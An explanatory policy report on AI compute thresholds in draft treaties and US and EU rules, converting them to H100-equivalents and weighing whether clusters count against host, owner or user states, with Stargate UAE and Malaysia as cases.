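# Which states would be inspected under an AI compute threshold: mapping the world's AI chips, data centers and training runs

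## What has to be counted, and why the line matters

Several proposed international agreements would control the development of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and outsiders can count chips more easily than they can examine data or software. The proposals therefore set a computing threshold. Anyone who holds more than X chips, or trains a model with more than Y arithmetic operations, would have to admit inspectors.

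Which states would be inspected depends on the X and Y that negotiators write into the text, and also on how much computing power is in each country, who owns it and what they use it for. Governments do not publish complete information on those facts, so anyone who wants the list has to estimate it. Changing X can make the list much longer or shorter, and a negotiator would want to know by how much before agreeing to the number.

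### Chips, clusters and cloud regions

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. The model treaty they drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* instead measures the computing capacity of a whole cluster.

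A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one task. Without a defined boundary, an owner could describe one large cluster as many small ones. Scher and colleagues count chips together if they are in the same place, if the links between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if the chips are networked to run work jointly. Under that wording, three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building count together even if no cable connects them.

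A data center is the building around the chips, with its power supply and cooling. It may hold one AI cluster, several, or only ordinary servers, so counting buildings is a poor substitute for counting chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 5,427 data centers in the United States in 2025, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. Few people would rank China fourth in AI hardware, and the editors warn that these counts do not reflect a facility's size or computing capacity.

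Governments, private companies and public cloud providers all run AI clusters, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*. A cloud is "public" only in the sense that any paying customer can rent the machines. Cloud providers divide their business into regions. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, describe a region as a group of linked data centers in one area, which the provider names after a nearby city. A developer who rents AI chips has to pick a region, and some regions offer older chips than others or no AI chips at all.

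### Speed and total

FLOP and FLOP/s look almost alike and measure different things. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation (the letters stand for "floating-point operation"), and the total number of FLOP that go into training a model gives the size of the training run. FLOP/s means operations per second, the speed of a chip or a cluster. The relation is that of distance to speed:

*total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds*

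An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a developer ran a thousand of them for thirty days at an average of 40 per cent of peak speed, the run would total about 10²⁴ FLOP. Four thousand chips would reach the same total in about a week, and sixteen would take about five years.

That last figure is why a limit on computing speed can support a limit on total computation. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of any cluster larger than sixteen H100s. Training past the limit on unmonitored hardware would then be impracticably slow. The protection weakens if people learn to train across many small clusters at once, so Scher and colleagues worry about the links between machines as well as the machines themselves.

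Chips also differ in speed, so a simple count would give a 2017 chip the same weight as a 2026 one. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the capacity of one H100. Scher and colleagues define the unit by 16-bit operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers 16 binary digits long. The research group Epoch AI uses 8-bit operations in its open database, *AI Chip Sales*, reasoning that the major laboratories now widely train and run models in that format. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The two definitions usually give similar ratios because chips generally run about twice as fast on numbers half as long. Both use the chips' specified speeds, which chips can fall short of in real use.

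### Holding chips and training models

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two violations that an agreement could check for, unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs. Some of the proposed thresholds apply to data centers and others to training runs.

A possession trigger makes a state or site subject to inspection if it holds more than a set amount of AI computing capacity, most naturally measured in FLOP/s or H100e. The trigger applies however the chips are used, so a country that only runs finished models for customers can cross the threshold just as a country that trains models can. The drafters have to decide whether the threshold applies to a whole state or to a single cluster. For example, a state with twenty separate clusters of 1,000 H100e each has 20,000 H100e in total, which is well above a threshold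 of 10,000 H100e per state, but each cluster is far below a threshold of 10,000 H100e per cluster.

A training-run trigger makes a state or site inspectable when someone trains a model there using more than a set total of FLOP. Because the obligation attaches to an event, a state may cross the threshold in March and have nothing to inspect in June, and a large holder of chips that trains no models never crosses it. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Under that definition, a company that further trains a finished foreign model is conducting a training run, and may cross the threshold in a country where nobody has ever built a model from scratch.

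To apply the possession trigger, an analyst needs a count of chips by location. The training-run trigger requires a list of models, an estimate of the operations used to train each one, and the location of the training, which developers do not always disclose.

### Declaration and inspection

A declaration is a state's own account of what it holds or plans to do, and an inspection is a visit by outsiders to check that account. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who survey eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect most existing hardware to come under control through declarations that states make when they join an agreement. Inspectors then visit the declared sites. Wasil and colleagues write that inspectors at a data center would assess its size and check that the hardware and its use comply with the rules. They class these inspections among the methods that need the inspected state's permission,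 unlike satellite images, which other states can take without it.

The two duties need not begin at the same threshold, and a single treaty may set several. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer may do a small training run without telling anyone. Above a first threshold, the state must report the run before it starts, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing. Above a second, higher threshold, the run is illegal. Anyone estimating the inspected population, meaning the states and sites subject to inspection, should count from the lower threshold, because routine visits begin well below the more conspicuous threshold for the ban.

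The same draft would also let its executive council order challenge inspections at suspect sites. A threshold cannot predict where these would take place, so a count of states above the line includes only those under routine inspection. A state below the line could still be inspected if others suspected it of hiding something.

### Naming states and naming holdings

Some international rules are status-based, meaning that they assign duties to particular states or classes of state, and one can find out which states are covered by reading a list. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, gives nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states different obligations. Export controls often work this way too. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports a US rule of November 2026 that restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries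 under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more.

Other rules are activity-based, meaning they apply to any state that carries out a given activity or holds a given item. Compute thresholds are of this type. The 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 has the same form. It limits the size of an explosion and could apply to any nuclear power, but only the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it.

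A threshold worded neutrally may still cover few states. In an October 2023 census of the six largest cloud providers, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that the great majority of countries had no cloud region. A possession trigger set just below the holdings of the two largest powers would cover only those two states. Unlike a list of names, it would also cover any other state that later bought enough chips, without an amendment to the treaty. If the threshold stayed fixed, a state with aging hardware would remain covered until it scrapped or sold the chips. Draft treaties can also combine named states with thresholds. Scher and colleagues name the United States and China as the first members of their executive council, then apply the same thresholds to every party.

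### Estimating without a register

No official register of AI chips by country exists. Governments regard AI computing power as a strategic asset but, the OECD observes, do not systematically track where it is. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed would create a registry of chip locations. The US Congress was still negotiating the Chip Security Act in mid-November 2026. The version quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) would require exported chips to carry some means of detecting illegal diversion. Even if the act passes, it would not produce a world inventory, because it concerns the smuggling of American exports.

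Companies are no more forthcoming. Cloud providers treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed could or would give a figure. Richardson, Yi and colleagues catalogued 775 data center projects outside the United States for *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026), but could not find chip numbers for most of them. They add that some governments deliberately underreport what they have.

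The world total is easier to estimate, because a handful of companies design nearly all the chips and most of them report their revenue. Stanford HAI puts it at about 17.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, after growth of roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022. The figure is inferred from financial disclosures and analysts' reports. The last entry looks incomplete, because the series rises by half a million in the final quarter of 2025 after rising by almost four million in the quarter before. The stock has grown since. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

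Even a rough estimate of the world's total compute limits how many states could meet a given threshold. If the world has 17 million H100e, at most 17 states can hold a million each, and at most 170 can hold 100,000 each. At 10,000, the total sets no limit, because it would be enough for 1,700 states and there are fewer than 200. The real numbers must be far lower, because a few countries hold most of the chips. Finding them takes six steps.

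1. Fix the trigger. This means putting X or Y into a common unit, choosing between states and clusters, and settling awkward cases such as chips still in their crates. Epoch AI's sales figures count chips on delivery, before anyone has necessarily switched them on.

2. Assign each cluster to a state. The chips may stand in one country (the host state), belong to a company from another (the owner state) and do work for a customer from a third (the user state). Such splits are common. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) records.

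3. Gather data. Lists of cloud regions show where chips are available and leave out how many. Sales figures have the opposite fault. Lists of individual facilities give both, for the sites that researchers have found, so it is necessary to know their coverage, the share of the world's AI compute that they record. For Epoch AI's *AI data centers* it was an estimated 44 per cent in September 2026.

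4. Count the states above the line, and repeat the count for other plausible lines.

5. Test the count. Errors matter most for states near the line. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e for the chips that smugglers brought into China through 2025. That is an enormous uncertainty, and it would not remove China from a list of states with a million H100e, because on the same figures China's legal purchases and domestic production already exceed that amount. For a state close to the line, an error a tenth as large could decide the matter.

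6. Choose the line, and revise it. A lower line brings in more states and costs more to enforce. A fixed line also drifts as hardware improves. In August 2024 the largest data center on record held about 80,000 H100e, by the estimate of Epoch AI, so a trigger of 100,000 for a single site would have applied to nobody. By June 2025 the largest site held three times that threshold.

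## Putting the proposed triggers on one scale

Governments and researchers have written thresholds in at least four units: total training operations, operations per second, numbers of a particular Nvidia chip, and a performance score from US export law. Of the source texts, only the draft by Scher and colleagues proposes a treaty. The others are domestic laws or export rules, and most of them put duties on companies instead of opening states to inspection. They still show where governments have been willing to set a threshold and how they worded it.

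### The texts

Scher and colleagues propose one threshold for hardware and three for training. Under their draft, each party must place every cluster larger than 16 H100e in a declared facility that inspectors can access. Within 120 days, it must also hand over a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. Training runs above 10²² FLOP need the inspectors' approval, and runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal. The draft also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train a model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published many of them for anyone to download. The ban limits how much people can build on these published models, which a treaty cannot recall.

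The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and it requires the model's provider to notify the European Commission and assess the risks. These duties fall on whoever puts the model on the European market, wherever it was trained, so crossing the threshold does not by itself subject any state to inspection. The *Summary* of the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimates that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025.

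President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster. Anyone who acquired or possessed such a cluster had to tell the US government its location and computing power (Federal Register, 2024). That is close to the declaration a treaty would require, except that it went to the owner's own government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the Commerce Department, proposed to make the reports quarterly. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while the BIS rule was still a proposal.

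A week earlier, the outgoing administration had published its "diffusion rule", BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to almost any destination, with exceptions by country and quantity. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the quantities in round numbers of "advanced GPUs" (graphics processing units, the usual name for Nvidia's AI chips). Orders of up to about 1,700 needed no licence. In each country outside a group of 18 close allies, buyers without special status could together import up to 50,000, or 100,000 if the country's government signed an arrangement with Washington. A company that met US security standards could buy up to 320,000 over two years.

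The legal text states these limits in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the country cap as 790 million TPP, or 49,874 H100e. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, from an Indian defence institute, gives 26.9 million TPP for the small-order exception (1,698 H100e) and 5.064 billion for the company ceiling (319,697 H100e). These limits all applied to exports over a period, whereas a possession trigger would count a country's stock, including chips it had bought earlier or made itself.

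BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. In late February 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a possible successor, which Alper and Nellis of Reuters described on 5 March. Even installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence, foreign firms wanting up to 100,000 would need assurances from their government, and exports of 200,000 or more could depend on investment in American data centers. The draft also mentioned possible inspection visits by US officials. Alper and Nellis report these for installations of up to 200,000 chips, while Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports them for all installations above 1,000. The visits might therefore have begun only above 100,000 chips or as low as 1,000, and no final text appeared to settle the matter. Freifeld (2026), in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned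 rule on AI chip exports*, reported on 13 March that the department had dropped the plan without giving a reason.

The newest US threshold took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP, about 758 H100e, to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the same rule formally rescinds most of the diffusion rule. The threshold counts only the computing power provided to those companies, so a data center with a hundred times that capacity and no such customers stays below it.

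### From training runs to chips

To put a training threshold on the same scale as a chip threshold, one has to assume how long the run lasts. Rearranging the formula for total FLOP gives

*N = C / (P × u × t)*

where *N* is the number of H100e, *C* the training threshold in FLOP, *P* the peak speed of one H100e (9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s), *u* the utilization, meaning the share of that peak the run achieves, and *t* the time in seconds.

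In a run of 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, at 40 per cent utilization, one H100e performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. Reaching 10²² FLOP in such a run therefore takes about 3 H100e, 10²³ takes 32, 10²⁴ takes 325, 10²⁵ takes 3,250 and 10²⁶ takes 32,500.

These are the smallest clusters that could cross each threshold in 90 days if they did nothing else. A state with 325 H100e in one cluster could break the draft treaty's ban within that time, but we can't tell from this calculation whether it would. The required cluster size also depends on the assumptions. A 30-day run needs three times as many chips. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is twice as fast, and 50 per cent utilization in their estimates. Both assumptions are realistic, if optimistic, and together they cut the requirement by a factor of 2.5, from 32,500 H100e to 13,000 for 10²⁶ FLOP.

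The conversion also shows how closely the cluster and training-run thresholds in a single text match. In the 2023 order, the cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second was about 101,000 H100e at 16-bit precision, three times what a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP requires. A company with 60,000 H100s could have trained a reportable model in seven weeks without having a cluster to report, though it would still have had to report the model.

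The draft treaty's chip and training limits fit together more closely, but they still leave gaps. Sixteen H100e running for a year at 40 per cent utilisation perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is a fifth of the 10²⁴ at which training is banned and twenty times the 10²² at which inspectors must approve a run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people could pass 10²² FLOP on undeclared chips, which they estimate would take 7.3 days, but they rely on 10²⁴ taking two years. The 10²³ limit on further training is easier to evade than the ban. On their assumptions, an undeclared cluster at the 16-chip limit could reach it in about 73 days.

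### Megawatts, dollars and newer chips

Including the rest of the server and the cooling, 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each. The draft treaty's hardware threshold is 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. They draw about 19 kilowatts and would fit in a room. A site with 100,000 H100s costs about $3 billion in chips, draws 120 megawatts and needs its own arrangements with an electricity company.

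The March 2026 steps are counted in chips and must also be converted to H100e. Alper and Nellis don't name a chip model, but TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's account, specifies Nvidia's GB300 for the steps at 1,000 and 200,000. Nvidia sells these in racks of 72 and rates a rack at 360,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That rating assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Without it, the speed is half as high, so each chip performs about 2,500 trillion operations a second, or 2.5 H100e. The three steps become roughly 2,500, 250,000 and 500,000 H100e.

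Strictly, a GB300 is a module that holds two of these GPUs and a CPU. The press accounts use the term "GB300 GPUs", so the conversion here counts single GPUs. If the drafters meant modules, all three figures double.

### Why sixteen, and whether it is too few

The threshold of 16 H100e is far below every other hardware threshold on the list. Scher and colleagues chose it mainly to match their training limits, which are also low. Nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the resulting model is dangerous, so they prefer to err on the side of caution.

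They had other reasons not to set the line even lower. Few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, so hobbyists would not cross the line by accident. MIRI compares 16 H100e to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Smaller clusters are also harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Even so, they say the line may have to drop to 8. According to the treaty text on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues for a halt, 16 is already twice the limit that the book calls clearly safe.

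A limit of 16 H100s can also look far too strict. The largest training runs known when the draft appeared used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the resulting models had caused no catastrophe. At 50 per cent utilization and 16-bit precision, 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to do that much computation. If better algorithms cut the computation needed tenfold, and it is enough that an unmonitored cluster would take 50 years to match those models, the limit could be about 64 H100s, four times as high.

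The reply is that the draft bans everything above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit 500 times lower than the largest runs of 2025. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilization, 64 H100s would pass that limit in about six months. A tenfold allowance for algorithms is also modest. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which would use up the allowance in about two years.

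So most of the disagreement about the hardware threshold of 16 is about the training ban at 10²⁴. Someone who accepts the ban has good reason to accept a hardware threshold of about this size, while someone who would allow training up to the level of 2025 has no reason to. Either way, if clusters below 100 chips are hard to find, enforcing a threshold of 16 depends heavily on sales records, mandatory reporting and the diligence of each state's own police. Scher and colleagues mention a gentler sequence, in which states would declare sites above 100,000 H100e within the first ten days, sites above 10,000 in the following thirty, and smaller ones later. They worry that the delay would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

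### What counts toward the total

Two treaties with the same numerical threshold can cover different hardware, because coverage also depends on their rules for which chips qualify, how to measure chip speed and where one cluster ends.

Scher and colleagues define a "covered chip cluster" broadly. Their examples include every supercomputer, a group of 32 of Google's TPUv6e chips and a single rack of Nvidia's GB200, the generation before the GB300. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, that rack of 72 is eleven times the threshold, and seven GB300s are enough to cross it. As hardware improves, a threshold that equalled two ordinary servers in 2023 comes to equal less than one. The American export rules apply only to chips in particular control categories, so a country could have a very large cluster of Chinese-made processors without using any of its quota.

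The number of chips needed to reach a threshold depends on the precision at which operations are counted. Mayer Brown quotes the text proposed under the 2023 order as covering a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ "integer or floating-point" operations a second, "without sparsity", but the quoted clause names no precision. About 101,000 H100s reach that threshold in 16-bit operations, and half as many reach it in 8-bit operations. If the text had allowed sparsity to count, a quarter as many would have been enough in 8-bit operations.

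Multiplying speed by bit length, as TPP does, removes most of this ambiguity for an H100, but not for newer chips. Nvidia rates the GB300 at about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which is six times its 16-bit speed rather than the usual four. The chip therefore scores 40,000 TPP at 16 bits and 60,000 at 4 bits. US export rules use the highest score. The diffusion rule's country cap of 790 million TPP would have allowed about 20,000 GB300s using the 16-bit score and 13,000 using the 4-bit score. Scher and colleagues use the same formula without stating which precision to apply, and a final treaty text would have to specify one.

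The triggers differ most in how they define the boundary of a cluster. The draft treaty joins machines whose links carry more than 25 gigabits a second. The US proposal of 2024 set the threshold at 300 gigabits a second and joined machines "transitively", so if A connects to B and B to C, all three count as one cluster. The rule of November 2026 adds up capacity at a single data center or across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. The diffusion rule did not use clusters and counted by country instead. According to Bloomberg, the top step of the March 2026 draft applied to the chips that one company owned in one country.

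Whether linked sites are counted together can decide whether a holder is covered. Consider an operator with four sites of 300 H100e each, all serving Chinese companies. Each site is under the 758 H100e threshold of the November rule, but if the sites are linked, their total of 1,200 is over it. Developers can spread a single piece of work over several sites, so a definition that counts each data center separately will miss some clusters that work as one. A definition that follows every network link would group sites that don't work together, since nearly all data centers connect to one another somehow. An inspector would therefore need to know how the operator uses the links as well as how fast they are.

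### The triggers in H100-equivalents

The table lists the proposed triggers from lowest to highest. For triggers based on training runs, it gives the size of the cluster needed to cross the threshold in 90 days at 40 per cent utilization. The last two columns treat every H100e as an actual H100 at 2025 prices and exclude the cost of buildings. They overstate the power that GB300s would draw, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

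| Trigger | Type and status | H100e | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored training, 10²² FLOP | Draft treaty | 3 | 4 kW | $0.1 million |
| Covered chip cluster | Draft treaty | 16 | 19 kW | $0.5 million |
| Ban on further training of older models, 10²³ FLOP | Draft treaty | 32 | 39 kW | $1 million |
| Ban on training, 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft treaty | 325 | 0.4 MW | $10 million |
| Remote access for companies from embargoed countries, 12 million TPP | US export rule, in force since November 2026 | 758 | 0.9 MW | $24 million |
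| Small orders without a licence | US diffusion rule, rescinded | 1,700 | 2 MW | $53 million |
| First step, 1,000 GB300s | US draft export rule, withdrawn March 2026 | 2,500 | 3 MW | $79 million |
| Systemic-risk models, 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act, domestic law | 3,250 | 4 MW | $100 million |
| Reportable training, 10²⁶ FLOP | US order of 2023, revoked | 32,500 | 39 MW | $1 billion |
| Country cap | US diffusion rule, rescinded | 50,000 | 60 MW | $1.6 billion |
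| Country cap with government arrangement | US diffusion rule, rescinded | 100,000 | 120 MW | $3.1 billion |
| Reportable cluster, 10²⁰ operations a second | US order of 2023, revoked | 101,000 | 121 MW | $3.2 billion |
| Second step, 100,000 GB300s | US draft export rule, withdrawn March 2026 | 250,000 | 300 MW | $8 billion |
| Ceiling for an approved company | US diffusion rule, rescinded | 320,000 | 384 MW | $10 billion |
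| Third step, 200,000 GB300s | US draft export rule, withdrawn March 2026 | 500,000 | 600 MW | $16 billion |

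## Deciding which state a cluster counts against

The treaty must settle which state each chip counts against before a threshold of 50,000 H100e can be applied to any state. Chips in Malaysia may belong to an American company and be used by a Chinese one, and a negotiator could defend counting them against any of the three states.

### Host, owner and user

For inspections, the strongest case is for counting a cluster against its host state. Inspectors have to enter a building, and only the government that controls the territory can let them in, or send the police if the operator refuses. The territorial principle in law also supports this choice. As Richardson and colleagues explain, it lets a state claim jurisdiction over conduct that takes place on its soil or has substantial effects there, and governments commonly invoke it for data centers. Data centers also don't move, so a count by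 host state changes slowly.

The owner controls the machines, knows how many chips it has installed and who rents them, and can cut a customer off. Its home government can claim jurisdiction over its foreign operations under the nationality principle, which covers a state's citizens and companies abroad. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) gives two examples. The US CLOUD Act compels American providers to disclose data they control wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work, including abroad. Laws like these can produce records, but they don't entitle anyone to enter a site in another country. An owner state that promised inspections of its companies' foreign sites would still need each host state's consent.

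"Owner" is also ambiguous, because one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may sell the cloud service. Richardson and colleagues track the operator, meaning the company that runs the data center or provides cloud services from it. A treaty that counted clusters by owner would have to define which of these companies is the owner.

The user decides what is trained, so counting a cluster against the user's state suits a training-run trigger. It suits a possession trigger badly, because the largest users can own little of the hardware they use. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and OpenAI, like Anthropic, rents most of its hardware. Both rent mainly from American companies, so for them the owner and user rules mostly give the same state. The rules can give different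 states when customers rent across borders, as many do. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87 per cent of the world's cloud computing exports, so a count by user would attribute some American-run machines to states that have no AI chips on their territory. The count would also need constant revision. SpaceX expanded its data centers quickly and now rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. A similar deal across a border would shift thousands of chips from one state's total to another's without physically moving them.

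A treaty could count each cluster against both the host state and the owner's state. That would close some gaps, but the state totals would add up to more than the world's stock. For example, the maximum number of states that could each reach a million H100e would rise from 17 to 34.

### Three levels of control

Researchers who study "compute sovereignty" face the same problem, since they want to know which governments control the AI hardware a country depends on. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) split the question into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the vendors that supply the chips. They applied this test to nine public cloud providers that together hold roughly 70 per cent of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* lists them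 as Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe.

Thirty-three countries host at least one cloud region with AI chips, but only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have one run by a domestic company. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* counts 87 AI regions run by American companies, 39 by Chinese companies and six by European companies.

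The other host countries depend on American and Chinese companies for most of their AI regions. Of the 132 AI regions, 26 are in the United States and 22 in China, which leaves 84 elsewhere. European companies run at most six of the 84, so American or Chinese companies run at least 78. American companies must run at least 61 regions outside their own country, and Chinese companies at least 17 outside theirs.

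The third level, the nationality of the chip supplier, would be useless as a rule for inspections because it would assign nearly every cluster to the United States. Only the United States and China have domestic suppliers of AI chips, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, and American chipmakers account for more than 95 per cent of the world's accelerators. A vendor's sales records could still help inspectors check what a host has declared.

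The list of owner states is short partly because of the sample. The census included three European providers, which could have at most three European home states, so it could not have found more than five owner states in all. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that smaller local providers may contribute meaningfully to their home markets. The census also omits clusters outside the public cloud, including those that governments run for themselves.

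### Who runs the data centers outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues built a broader but rougher dataset. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, about each of 193 countries in turn, looking for "sovereign compute projects" such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. When that returned nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. People checked every entry against the underlying sources. The dataset contains 775 projects, some only planned, in 123 countries, with a combined value of $360 billion.

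The study used reported investment as a stand-in for computing capacity because chip numbers were missing. A plain count of projects would give a small government server room the same weight as a billion-dollar campus, and the choice of measure changes the results a great deal. American companies operate 18 per cent of the projects, but these account for 48 per cent of the value. Among projects reported to involve AI, their shares are 27 per cent by number and 56 per cent by value. Chinese companies operate 8 per cent of all projects, representing 5 per cent of the value, and Chinese-run projects outside China account for only 1 per cent of the value.

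Money is an imperfect measure of chips. A dollar buys more building where labor is cheap, large buyers get discounts, and a data center full of ordinary servers may cost a lot and hold no AI chips. A bigger problem is that Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the value. The American companies' share could therefore be anywhere from 48 per cent, if they run none of that remainder, to 84 per cent, if they run all of it. Among the projects with a known operator, it is about 75 per cent. The sample also understates China, where public information is scarce.

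In 26 countries, American companies were the only operators with identifiable investment, and in eight, Chinese companies were. The Chinese operators were concentrated in African and South Asian countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both American and Chinese operators. Huynh describes Malaysia as hosting both Amazon and Alibaba, but it is not among those five, so the lists are best read as a minimum.

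Richardson and colleagues then estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could reach by one route or the other. They take a figure of 54 per cent for the share on American soil and add the American-operated share of the rest:

*0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76*

Counting clusters by host or operator, rather than by host alone, raises the American share from about half to about three-quarters. Both inputs are uncertain. The 54 per cent comes from Synergy Research Group's tally of very large data centers in general, which may not be distributed in the same way as AI chips. A legal claim is also weaker than control, which depends on whether the company cooperates and whether the host objects.

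### Stargate UAE under each rule

Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, the first phase of a campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described it as the work of a consortium of American partners led by G42, an Emirati AI company. The American partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes G42 as controlled by its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who is the UAE's national security adviser.

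By host, the whole cluster counts against the United Arab Emirates. By owner, it counts against the Emirates if G42 holds title to the chips, and against the United States if Oracle or another American partner does. Under Richardson and colleagues' definition, Oracle would be an operator if it sold cloud services from the site, even if G42 owned everything in it. By user, OpenAI's work counts against the United States. But Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to advanced models. That work would count against the Emirates, and the two states' shares could change from week to week. By chip vendor, the cluster counts against the United States because the hardware is Nvidia's.

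The cluster is not yet running. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December 2026 that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site was entering commissioning, the testing that comes before a data center opens. At 1.2 kilowatts per H100, 200 megawatts could power about 167,000 H100e, and more with newer chips. Under a host rule with a threshold of 100,000 H100e, those two buildings would put the UAE on the list once they were full. Under an owner rule, if the chips were American-owned, they would add nothing to the Emirati total, and the United States would be on the list with or without them.

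### Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia

When Chinese companies rent AI chips in Southeast Asia, a single deal can involve three states. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 20,000 H100e in a Malaysian data center owned by an American cloud provider, and the threshold is 10,000. A host rule makes Malaysia subject to inspection. An owner rule adds the chips to an American total already in the millions, and a user rule adds them to China's. Neither of those two rules puts a new state on the list, and under both, Malaysia has no obligation to admit inspectors, although only its government can give them access to the data center.

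Training makes the mismatch worse. Those 20,000 H100e could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 40 per cent utilization. If the treaty assigned training runs to the host state, Malaysia would appear among the states that train very large models even if no Malaysian had worked on one. If it assigned them to the user's state, the run would count against China, which seems closer to the purpose of a training limit. But inspectors would then need the cloud provider's customer records to know that the run was Chinese.

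The US export rule of November 2026 already depends on who uses a data center, regardless of who owns it. The rule applies only if the exporter knows about the customers, so a company could evade it by renting through a local subsidiary unless someone checks who the subsidiary's parent is.

Malaysia has reasons to dislike any rule that makes it answer for foreign companies. Huynh describes its policy as a hedge. It hosts providers from both the United States and China so that neither can threaten it by cutting off access, and it has reaffirmed its "neutrality" in AI under pressure to choose a side. A host rule would put the burden of inspection on Malaysia for machines that mostly serve others. An owner rule would remove that burden but let the United States and China answer for buildings on Malaysian soil.

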